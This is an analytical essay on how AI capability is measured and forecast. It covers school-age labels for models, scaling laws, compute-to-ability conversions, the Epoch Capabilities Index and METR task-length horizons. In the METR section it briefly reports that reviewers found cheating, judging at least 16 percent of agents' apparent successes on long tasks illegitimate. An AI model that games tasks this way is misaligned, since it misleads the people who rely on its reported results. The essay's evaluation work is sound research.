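The clearest failures so far come from personality tests. These often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". A model that agrees with everything will agree with both, and the two answers cancel out to an average score. Sühr and colleagues report that some models answer this way, so they can appear to have an ordinary human personality when they only tend to agree with statements.

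For tests of ability, the evidence is mixed. If an exam worked the same way for people and models, both should find the same questions hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation, on most datasets, between how hard questions were for language models and several human-based measures of difficulty. But *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.67 between human and model accuracy on 160 puzzles that required finding the best explanation of some facts. When at least three quarters of the models failed a puzzle, only about 49 percent of people solved it. The two studies used different questions and measures of difficulty, so both could be right.

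Even translating a test can break invariance among models. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that translation significantly changed the difficulty of 48 percent of the questions relative to the others. If translation can change what a test measures in models, it would be surprising if an exam for American teenagers measured the same thing in a model as in a teenager.

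Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are still good at ranking models against one another. When other researchers rebuilt two well-known image recognition tests from scratch, the models' accuracy changed but their order did not. GPT-4's exam results are therefore decent evidence that it was better than GPT-3.5, but much weaker evidence that it was as capable as a particular kind of teenager.

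### The objections of 2024

Critics of *Situational Awareness* mostly listed things that high schoolers could do and GPT-4 could not, rather than arguing from measurement theory. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, called the "smart high schooler" label the first of the essay's leaps of faith. Models couldn't drive, and they couldn't handle a car dealership's customers without public embarrassment. GPT-4 multiplied small numbers well, but its accuracy never passed 10 percent once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a test made up of abstract puzzles, the best system solved 43 percent, while people averaged 84 percent. Models also invented court cases, which a high schooler helping with a legal brief would almost certainly not do. Kannegieter argued that models as smart as high schoolers would already be doing many more jobs.

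Other critics replied that whether the label fits depends on what one measures. One reviewer, who agreed with much of the essay, thought the label reasonable by some measures but possibly too generous by a factor of about 100,000 for long-term planning. If that factor refers to the length of the plan, it is roughly the ratio of a nine-month school year to four minutes.

Aschenbrenner had partly anticipated these objections. He admitted that GPT-4 was uneven, but believed that the raw intelligence was mostly there and that the model only needed "unhobbling", meaning the removal of obstacles that kept it from using that intelligence. He compared it to a smart new employee who had arrived five minutes ago.

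Kannegieter answered that tools don't give a model the judgement to use them. A model with internet access still has to choose what to look up and which results to rely on. Step-by-step reasoning helps only if the model picks the right steps.

Aschenbrenner's reply could excuse any failure. To be testable, it has to predict that a failure will disappear when engineers improve the software around a model without changing the model. This sometimes happens. In a recent experiment by the company Robocurve, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a pair of robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that it succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with better ones, and that the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. The model was already capable of the task, but the original controls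 had hindered it.

Other fixes add an ability instead of bringing out one the model already had. When a model multiplies two long numbers by writing and running a program, the answer is correct, but the program did the multiplication. An employer has no reason to care about this difference, which matters only when someone claims that the model had the ability from the start.

### Which failures have gone

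Many of Kannegieter's examples are now out of date. A model that can run code can do long multiplication. In the Korean exam, Claude used a program to check its answers to two probability questions that involved many combinations. OpenAI's o3 scored above the human average on the original ARC puzzles in December 2024, five months after he cited them. He also wrote that models could produce snippets of code but failed when asked for simple adjustments. OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

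His broadest claim, that large language models cannot reason, has aged the worst. In November 2026 researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. The AI could not have copied the proof, because nobody had solved the problem before. A definition of reasoning that only people can meet would no longer help predict what AI can do.

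Some of his examples have lasted longer. In 2025 a judge in Wyoming sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had made up. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but specialised systems drive them, so they don't show that a chatbot could. The best language models still can't do ordinary housework, at least when they control a humanoid robot. In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis tested nine of them on a simulated robot. According to Laurente-Ticong, all nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, and Astra also got full marks for playing a toy piano. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The robot's hands or the software that moves them may have caused much of this failure, as they did with the bottles.

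Kannegieter's objection to putting people and models on one axis holds up best. He thought a single axis hides how differently their strengths and weaknesses are distributed. His argument doesn't depend on any particular failure, so it can remain true even after models no longer fail at anything on his list.

### Famous theorems and neon signs

The contrast is sharper than it was in 2024 because the strengths have grown so much. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes models that contribute to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign in a photograph. In another, it must count how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no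 steam rising from them.

The Google team wrote 544 such questions in groups of four, each made up of one question and close variants of it. On a single try, the five best of the 18 models tested got between 96 and 98 percent right. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86 percent. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. But this consistency matters to people who rely on a system for routine work.

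Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting the models think for longer helped far less with images than with text. The Korean exam offers slight evidence of the same weakness. The AI search engine Perplexity left only two of the 74 questions unanswered, and both required reading a chart or graph.

The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The benchmark is therefore a collection of known weak spots, and these results don't show that models usually fail at easy things. Most people can answer the questions, but that doesn't mean a person could answer all 544 several times without a mistake. Google's announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, says that the leading models improved significantly on these questions within six months, and invites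 the public to send in new ones that models still get wrong.

### Whether any single age fits

A school grade is a useful label for a child because it implies much about what the child can do. A twelfth grader can usually do what a tenth grader can, and more. GPT-4 already did not fit this pattern in 2023, when it scored 60 out of 150 on the mathematics competition for students up to twelfth grade but only 30 on the one for students up to tenth grade. Two scores on short contests are weak evidence, but the examples of the neon signs and the Riemann hypothesis also suggest that no single age matches both the mathematics AI systems can do and the mistakes they make.

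Averaging a model's exam results doesn't help much. GPT-4 scored at about the 99th percentile on GRE Verbal and around the 15th on AP English Literature. The midpoint, the 57th percentile, would suggest a slightly above-average English student, which is far from either result. A narrower label, such as "scores like the top tenth of SAT candidates in reading", is less exciting but identifies the skill measured and the comparison group.

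The label's poor fit weakens Aschenbrenner's graph more than his forecast, because a system with uneven abilities could automate AI research while still failing at things that children do easily. It could also excel at mathematics but fail as a researcher because of one weakness that no exam tests. Calling a system a high schooler or a PhD doesn't help determine whether it can automate AI research, and the only way to find out is to look at the research it does.

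Aschenbrenner also used the labels to estimate a speed, writing that AI was developing at roughly three times the pace of a child. If GPT-2 was equivalent to a four-year-old in 2019, that pace makes GPT-4 equivalent to a sixteen-year-old in 2023 and its successor to a person of about twenty-eight at the end of 2027. The reviewer who worried about long-term planning thought the pace was closer to that of an ordinary child, which would have made GPT-4 equivalent to an eight-year-old. Both were writing about the same model in the same year, and no exam could have settled which estimate was right.

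## Turning computing power into units of human ability

Aschenbrenner's third premise, that equal numbers of orders of magnitude bring equal steps in ability, turns a forecast of computing power into a forecast of AGI. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". A logarithm rises by the same amount whenever the resources grow tenfold, so going from 10 units to 100 would add as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000. If Altman was defining intelligence, the premise is true by definition and gives no information about what a model can do. If he meant intelligence measured in some other way, the premise needs evidence, and people usually cite the scaling laws.

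### What scaling laws predict

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 10 percent has a loss of 2.30.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that loss falls smoothly as training compute C grows, roughly in proportion to 1/C^0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. If a model starts with a loss of 4, five tenfold increases lower it to 3.57, 3.18, 2.83, 2.52 and 2.25. The first increase removes 0.43 and the fifth only 0.27, so even the loss falls in equal steps only in percentage terms.

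Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss at this rate takes about a million times as much compute. The compute needed for each further improvement rises steeply, although the improvement looks steady on the logarithmic axes researchers usually use to plot scaling laws. Ord concludes that the laws show predictable but poor scaling, though he thinks the practical benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures.

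The laws also have a limited range. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their law would fail at or before about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Estimates of GPT-4's training compute are 9 to 46 times that. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a formula that includes a minimum loss above zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating any such law as a local description of the data, not as a universal theorem. Fitting a law also takes care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) could see no law when they tried only four combinations of training settings for each size of small model. They needed 256 to get an accurate one.

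Good evidence links a model's loss to its ability. Lourie and colleagues build on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data tend to have the same capabilities if they reach the same loss, even when their sizes and designs differ. This finding helps justify effective compute, which treats a better algorithm and a larger computer as interchangeable. But it doesn't show what a model will be able to do at a loss that no model has reached yet. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks, and thought smooth progress in loss might hide sudden changes in capability.

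### From predicting text to doing a task

A larger model can predict text better than a smaller one and still miss a question that the smaller one gets right. Suppose the smaller model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 20 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 10 percent. If the larger model gives them 30 and 35 percent, it predicts the correct answer better but chooses the wrong one.

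*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this effect through five families of models. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. Once the researchers took the wrong answers into account, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Predicting a model's score therefore requires predicting how much probability it will give the wrong answers as well as the right one.

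Whole benchmarks can behave irregularly too. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. One set of common-sense questions gave an irregular curve in one study and a clean one in another, apparently because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these problems.

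Aschenbrenner knew that people doubted the link between loss and performance. In a footnote to Situational Awareness he replies that benchmark scores also scale consistently, and that it is usually "just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". The best support for him came later, from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy directly from compute with the formula

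−ln(Q) = A / C^α,

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, and A and α take different values for each benchmark. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points.

This is impressive evidence that progress can be predictable, but it doesn't show that progress comes in equal steps. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln(Q). A model that starts at 10 percent accuracy then rises to 32, 56, 75, 87 and 93 percent. The first tenfold increase adds 22 points and the fifth adds 6. These six scores lie on a straight line on a log-log graph of −ln(Q) against compute, but they have to be converted back to show how many more questions the model will answer. Another benchmark with a different α would improve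 at a different rate, so an order of magnitude of compute doesn't correspond to a fixed gain even in test scores.

### Mental age and deviation scores

Even if we could forecast test scores perfectly, we would still need a way to convert them into human terms. Aschenbrenner's stages of childhood resemble mental age, a unit that psychologists tried more than a century ago. On Alfred Binet's intelligence scale, a child who performed like an average eight-year-old had a mental age of eight. Psychologists later divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100 to get the original intelligence quotient, or IQ.

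The steps on this scale were uneven even for children. *The Significance of the Binet Mental Ages* (1914) estimated that eleven-year-olds had an average mental age of about 10.6 on Binet's scale, twelve-year-olds about 10.9 and thirteen-year-olds probably no more than 11.4. Average mental age therefore probably rose by no more than about 0.8 years between the ages of eleven and thirteen.

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), Thurstone called mental age a failure because psychologists were using two definitions that led to inconsistencies. One defined the mental age of a test result as the age at which that result is average. The other defined it as the average age of the people who get that result. The two can disagree badly for adults. Suppose scores stop rising at sixteen, when the average is 50. By the first definition, a score of 50 fits every age from sixteen up, and a score of 60 fits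 no age. By the second, a score of 60 might have a mental age of 40 because the adults who took the test were 40 on average.

The old IQ formula also did not work for adults. Someone whose mental age stayed at sixteen would have an IQ of 100 at sixteen and 50 at thirty-two without becoming less able. Test makers now use deviation scores, which compare people with others of about their own age. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. An IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above average, at about the 84th percentile.

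Deviation scores work for adults, but equal differences in score aren't necessarily equal differences in ability. In *The Unit of Measurement in Education Scales*, Thurstone objected to using a similar measure of spread as a unit because the spread changes with age. By the same reasoning, one standard deviation among teenagers taking a university entrance test may be a much larger or smaller difference in ability than one standard deviation among AI researchers.

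### Greenblatt's conversions

The most explicit attempt to convert compute into human ability is *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* by Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt asks how much better AI would become after it had taken over AI research. He guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute could bring three times as many copies of the system, with each copy running 1.25 times as fast and doing its work better.

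He expresses the gain in quality in two ways. One is a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as moving from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th best. He intends this measure only for systems already in about the top quarter of people. For a system that has passed everyone, he asks how many Earths it would take to find a person that good. The other measure, which he prefers overall, is a gain of about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession.

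Part of his evidence comes from the exams that OpenAI gave to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He converts each model's percentile into standard deviations, assuming that people's scores follow a bell curve, and finds the difference between the two models. He uses the version of GPT-4 without image input because GPT-3.5 could not read images. The table applies his method to five of the exams.

| Exam | GPT-3.5's percentile | GPT-4's percentile | Gain in standard deviations |
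|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school entrance) | 40th | 83rd | 1.2 |
| GRE Quantitative | 25th | 62nd | 1.0 |
| GRE Verbal | 63rd | 96th | 1.4 |
| GRE Writing | 54th | 54th | 0 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th | 90th | 2.6 |

Greenblatt also calculates a gain of 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT and 1.9 on AP Calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, and concludes that one order of magnitude adds about one standard deviation. That fairly summarizes the middle of the range, but the gains vary widely. The same increase in compute brought no measurable improvement in one kind of writing and a huge one on the bar exam, although the bar exam percentiles depend on a doubtful comparison group.

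Greenblatt's other main evidence is OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason before they answer. On the Codeforces programming contests and AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, o1 did about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 did about one better than o1. OpenAI said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt had to guess that the increase from o1-preview to o1 was about as large, and he counted compute in only one stage of training.

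Comparisons with other kinds of intelligence suggest higher figures. The relation between brain size and IQ in people implies perhaps two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests two to four. Greenblatt gives these less weight than the record of language models, but they raise his estimate. He puts it at a bit above one standard deviation "with huge error bars", and admits that he applies the spread of scores in broad populations, such as SAT candidates, to professions.

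### Three endpoints from the same compute

Suppose an AI system now gains five orders of magnitude of effective compute. For the mental-age scale, assume that GPT-2 was like a four-year-old and GPT-4 like a seventeen-year-old, and that effective compute grew by five orders of magnitude between them. For Greenblatt's scales, assume that the system starts at the 75th percentile of a profession with two million members.

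| Scale | Start | Gain from five orders | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental age | 17 years | 13 years | 30 years |
| Standard deviations | 0.7 above the median | 5 × 1.2 = 6 | 6.7 above the median, or the best person on about 40,000 Earths |
| Rank | 500,000th | 20⁵ = 3.2 million-fold | the best person on about six Earths |

Mental age is the least informative scale. A thirty-year-old might be an AI researcher or never have used a computer, and thirty-year-olds as a group don't clearly outperform twenty-five-year-olds. Both professional scales place the system above the best living person, one narrowly and the other by an enormous margin.

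They diverge because a bell curve thins out faster and faster towards its end. In a profession of two million, moving from one standard deviation above the median to two improves a person's rank about 7-fold. The third standard deviation improves it 17-fold, the fourth 43-fold, and the fifth about 110-fold. A gain of 1.2 standard deviations matches a 20-fold gain in rank only around the top 7 percent. Above that point, the standard deviation rule implies faster progress.

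Greenblatt expects the standard deviation rule to be too fast near the top of the human range, judging by how long AI has historically taken to pass from ordinary to top human performance. He expects the rank rule to be too slow beyond that range. He guesses that the best Go program anyone could now build would have perhaps three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than it takes to beat the best human, and would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank rule, at 20-fold per order of magnitude, getting that far would take almost seven orders.

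The size of the unit matters even more than the choice of scale. If each order of magnitude brought only half a standard deviation, the system in the example would rank about 1,500th in its profession, which is excellent but not better than everyone else. Greenblatt also meant his figures to apply to progress after AI has automated AI research, mostly through better algorithms. He has since said that his estimates for models at today's level would probably be substantially lower. The example therefore illustrates how the scales behave and is not a forecast for 2027.

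None of the three endpoints includes the extra copies and speed. Over five orders of magnitude, Greenblatt's figures give 243 times as many copies, each about three times as fast, so together they do roughly 740 times as much work. A company might care more about that increase than about whether each copy was slightly better than its best employee, but a label such as "expert" would not show it.

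A straight line on one of these scales can be a curve on another. Progress that is steady in standard deviations accelerates when measured by rank, even if the axis shows rank in factors of ten, and steady progress in rank slows when converted to standard deviations. An author who chooses the spacing of the levels can make any rising line straight or curved, so the straight line through Aschenbrenner's labels is not evidence that ability rises in equal steps.

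### Checking a conversion against later models

A defender of these conversions can reply that an imperfect unit can still be useful. Doctors can predict a great deal from a patient's rating of pain out of ten, although nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 7 to 8. If a rule connecting compute to ability keeps correctly predicting the abilities of new models, forecasters have good reason to use it, even if the steps on its scale may not be equal.

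The best checks so far support this reply for narrow predictions. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and recorded these predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

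Other results went against the trend. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of how it turned out, OpenAI's earlier models got worse as they got larger. GPT-4 then did far better than any of them, although extrapolating from their scores would have predicted a further decline.

Tests of conversions into human units have been much weaker. The o-series results fit a rule of one standard deviation per order of magnitude, and Greenblatt finds that they fit it better than the rank rule. But he compared the rules using existing results, which covered only two steps, one of unknown size. Nobody has recorded such a conversion in advance and tested it over close to five orders of magnitude. Krajewski and colleagues' successful predictions covered less than one order of magnitude.

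Models are also getting harder to test. When a model answers every question correctly, as Claude did on the questions it was given from the Korean entrance exam, the score no longer shows how many standard deviations above the students it is. Outsiders also usually have to guess how much compute a model used, so both quantities in the conversion are uncertain.

Greenblatt suggests another method that doesn't need compute. A company could record how long its models took to go from the level of its median researcher to that of its best few. If this took two years, five more years of progress at the same rate would cover two and a half gaps of that size. The company would have to wait until AI had passed through the human range at research, and then correct for any acceleration. The models might also improve in a different pattern from people.

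## Graphs built from test results: capability indices and task length

Some forecasters plot test results instead of compute, but a single test rarely lasts long enough to show a trend. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and the harder test that replaces one has its own scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of a forecaster in 2013, who might have extended the scores on a speech recognition test to 2015 but could not have guessed from them that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

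Two well-known graphs get around this by putting many tests on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each test's difficulty from models' scores, while METR's time horizon measures difficulty by how long the tasks take people.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

The ECI uses item response theory, a family of statistical models for estimating a trait that can't be observed directly, such as reading ability, from people's answers to test questions. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains that these models place people and questions on the same scale. A person will probably answer a question correctly if it is well below them on that scale and incorrectly if it is well above them.

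Epoch AI puts AI models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with C for capability, D for difficulty and α for slope. Epoch starts with only the scores and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best.

This works because models take overlapping sets of tests. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and compares their difficulty using models that have taken more than one. For example, it lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, as scoring 78 percent on a set of mock school competition problems and 19 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The model's odds of success were about 3.5 to 1 on the first and 0.23 to 1 on the second, or about 15 times lower. If both benchmarks had the same slope, every model's odds would be 15 times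 lower on FrontierMath than on the mock competition. The formula would then predict a FrontierMath score of about 6 percent for a model that had taken only the mock competition and scored 50 percent.

In practice the slopes differ, and Epoch fits all the data at once. This lets Epoch compare models from 2023 and 2026 even if they have no test in common, because the models released in between share tests with earlier and later ones.

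*A benchmark is a sensor* explains why one test can't cover the whole range of model ability. A test with 1,000 questions of about equal difficulty precisely separates models near that level but is nearly useless elsewhere. If the questions range from very easy to very hard, the test covers more models, but only a few questions are informative about each one, so the results are noisy.

The formula doesn't fix the units. The predicted scores would stay the same if you added 5 to every capability and every difficulty, or if you doubled them all and halved every slope. Epoch therefore assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. If the raw fit put those models at 1 and 3, each raw unit would equal 10 points, and a model with a raw capability of 4.2 would get 162.

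The index has no natural zero, so a model at 156 is not 20 percent more capable than one at 130. Epoch says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the steps comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

### What the index leaves out

The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol at the top of the ECI in July 2026 with 161.6, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.0. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the lead. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

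How fast the index rises also depends on which models are on the graph. The index gained 20 points in the about 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 11.6 points in the about 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, which looks like a slight slowdown. But Anthropic's own version of the index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. TheZvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress, but that this reading becomes untenable once the graph includes unreleased models.

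A single number also leaves out what a model is good at. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but 155 overall. A specialised model may get a low general score despite being excellent in its field. Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which inflates the index. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively, so the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models may be wider than it appears.

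Above all, ECI values don't correspond to levels of human ability, so a score of 155 can't be read as that of a student or an expert. Some forecasters therefore convert the index into METR's time horizon. They use Epoch's observation that, when it launched the index, a 5-point gain went with roughly a doubling of the horizon. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol should have about five times GPT-5's horizon.

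### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's scale is easier to interpret because its unit is an hour of human work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current method, which starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longest is to write a program that matches payments across time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes for it.

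METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

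success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the success rate is 50 percent, which is why H is known as the 50 percent time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, an agent would succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. This is the item response formula again, except that the logarithm of human time takes the place of a difficulty estimated from the models' own scores.

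METR says the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to mean how long an agent can work by itself. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. On individual tasks of about the horizon's length, an agent's chance of success can also be far from 50%. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

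### The trend and its revisions

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. METR was fairly confident that the rate was between one and four doublings a year. It wrote that if the trend continued for two to four more years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

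In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

The table shows estimates for five models on the enlarged collection. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

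| Model | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance that it would stay below 15 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Cotra doesn't take that figure literally, because METR had nearly run out of tasks that the model couldn't do. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR says in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

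To locate the 50 percent point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It also found cheating when it reviewed the longest tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours illegitimate.

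METR published a new version on November 20, 2026, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a work week and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

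The estimated growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although some tasks have few or no successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty throughout the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis counted people's failed attempts, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short.

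A steady doubling time may not mean steady improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easier range between 2023, with GPT-4, and December 2024, when o1 reached a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the rapid growth in horizons over that period may be due to the time scale rather than faster improvement.

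### From a horizon to a "superhuman coder"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turns time horizons into job-like milestones. The first is the superhuman coder, a system that does the coding for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027, followed by systems that surpass the best human researchers and then by superintelligence. One way the project estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive was to guess the horizon it would need and extend METR's trend to that length.

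The idea is that someone who can work unsupervised on a month-long project is doing most of an engineer's job. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that she would mainly expect models that could do 167-hour tasks, about a month of work, to speed up AI research. She also said that METR gets its dates only by extending the trend on its own tasks, without accounting for real-world factors or changes in the growth of compute.

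The calculation is short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour, and getting from there to 167 hours takes

log₂(167 / 1) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, that takes 52 months, until June 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes 30 months, until August 2027.

This assumes that succeeding half the time is good enough, but an employer would probably want more. METR's estimates from early 2026, which Metavert reports, put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 percent success (with an interval of 5 to 61 hours) but only about an hour and a half for 80 percent. Requiring 80 percent success therefore adds a factor of eight, or three more doublings. That ratio also fixes the shape of the curve (b = 2/3). On such a curve, the 99 percent horizon is almost 1,000 times shorter than the 50 percent one, so a model that could do 12-hour tasks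 half the time would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 44 seconds.

| Required task | Success rate | Doublings from one hour | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week (40 hours) | 50% | 5.3 | 37 | 21 |
| Work month (167 hours) | 50% | 7.4 | 52 | 30 |
| Work month | 80% | 10.4 | 73 | 42 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 50% | 11.0 | 77 | 44 |
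| Work year | 80% | 14.0 | 98 | 56 |
| Work month | 99% | 17.3 | 121 | 69 |

Counting from February 2025, these dates run from November 2026 to March 2035. The forecasts all extend the same kind of trend from the same model, so they differ only in the doubling time and in what the forecaster requires of the system. If the starting horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the largest error ErnestScribbler considered, each date would move by only five to eight months.

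So far, the faster trend has been more accurate. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, 19 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its time horizon is 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 3.6 months on average between the two releases. Under METR's original trend of doubling every seven months, it would not have reached 40 hours until March 2028.

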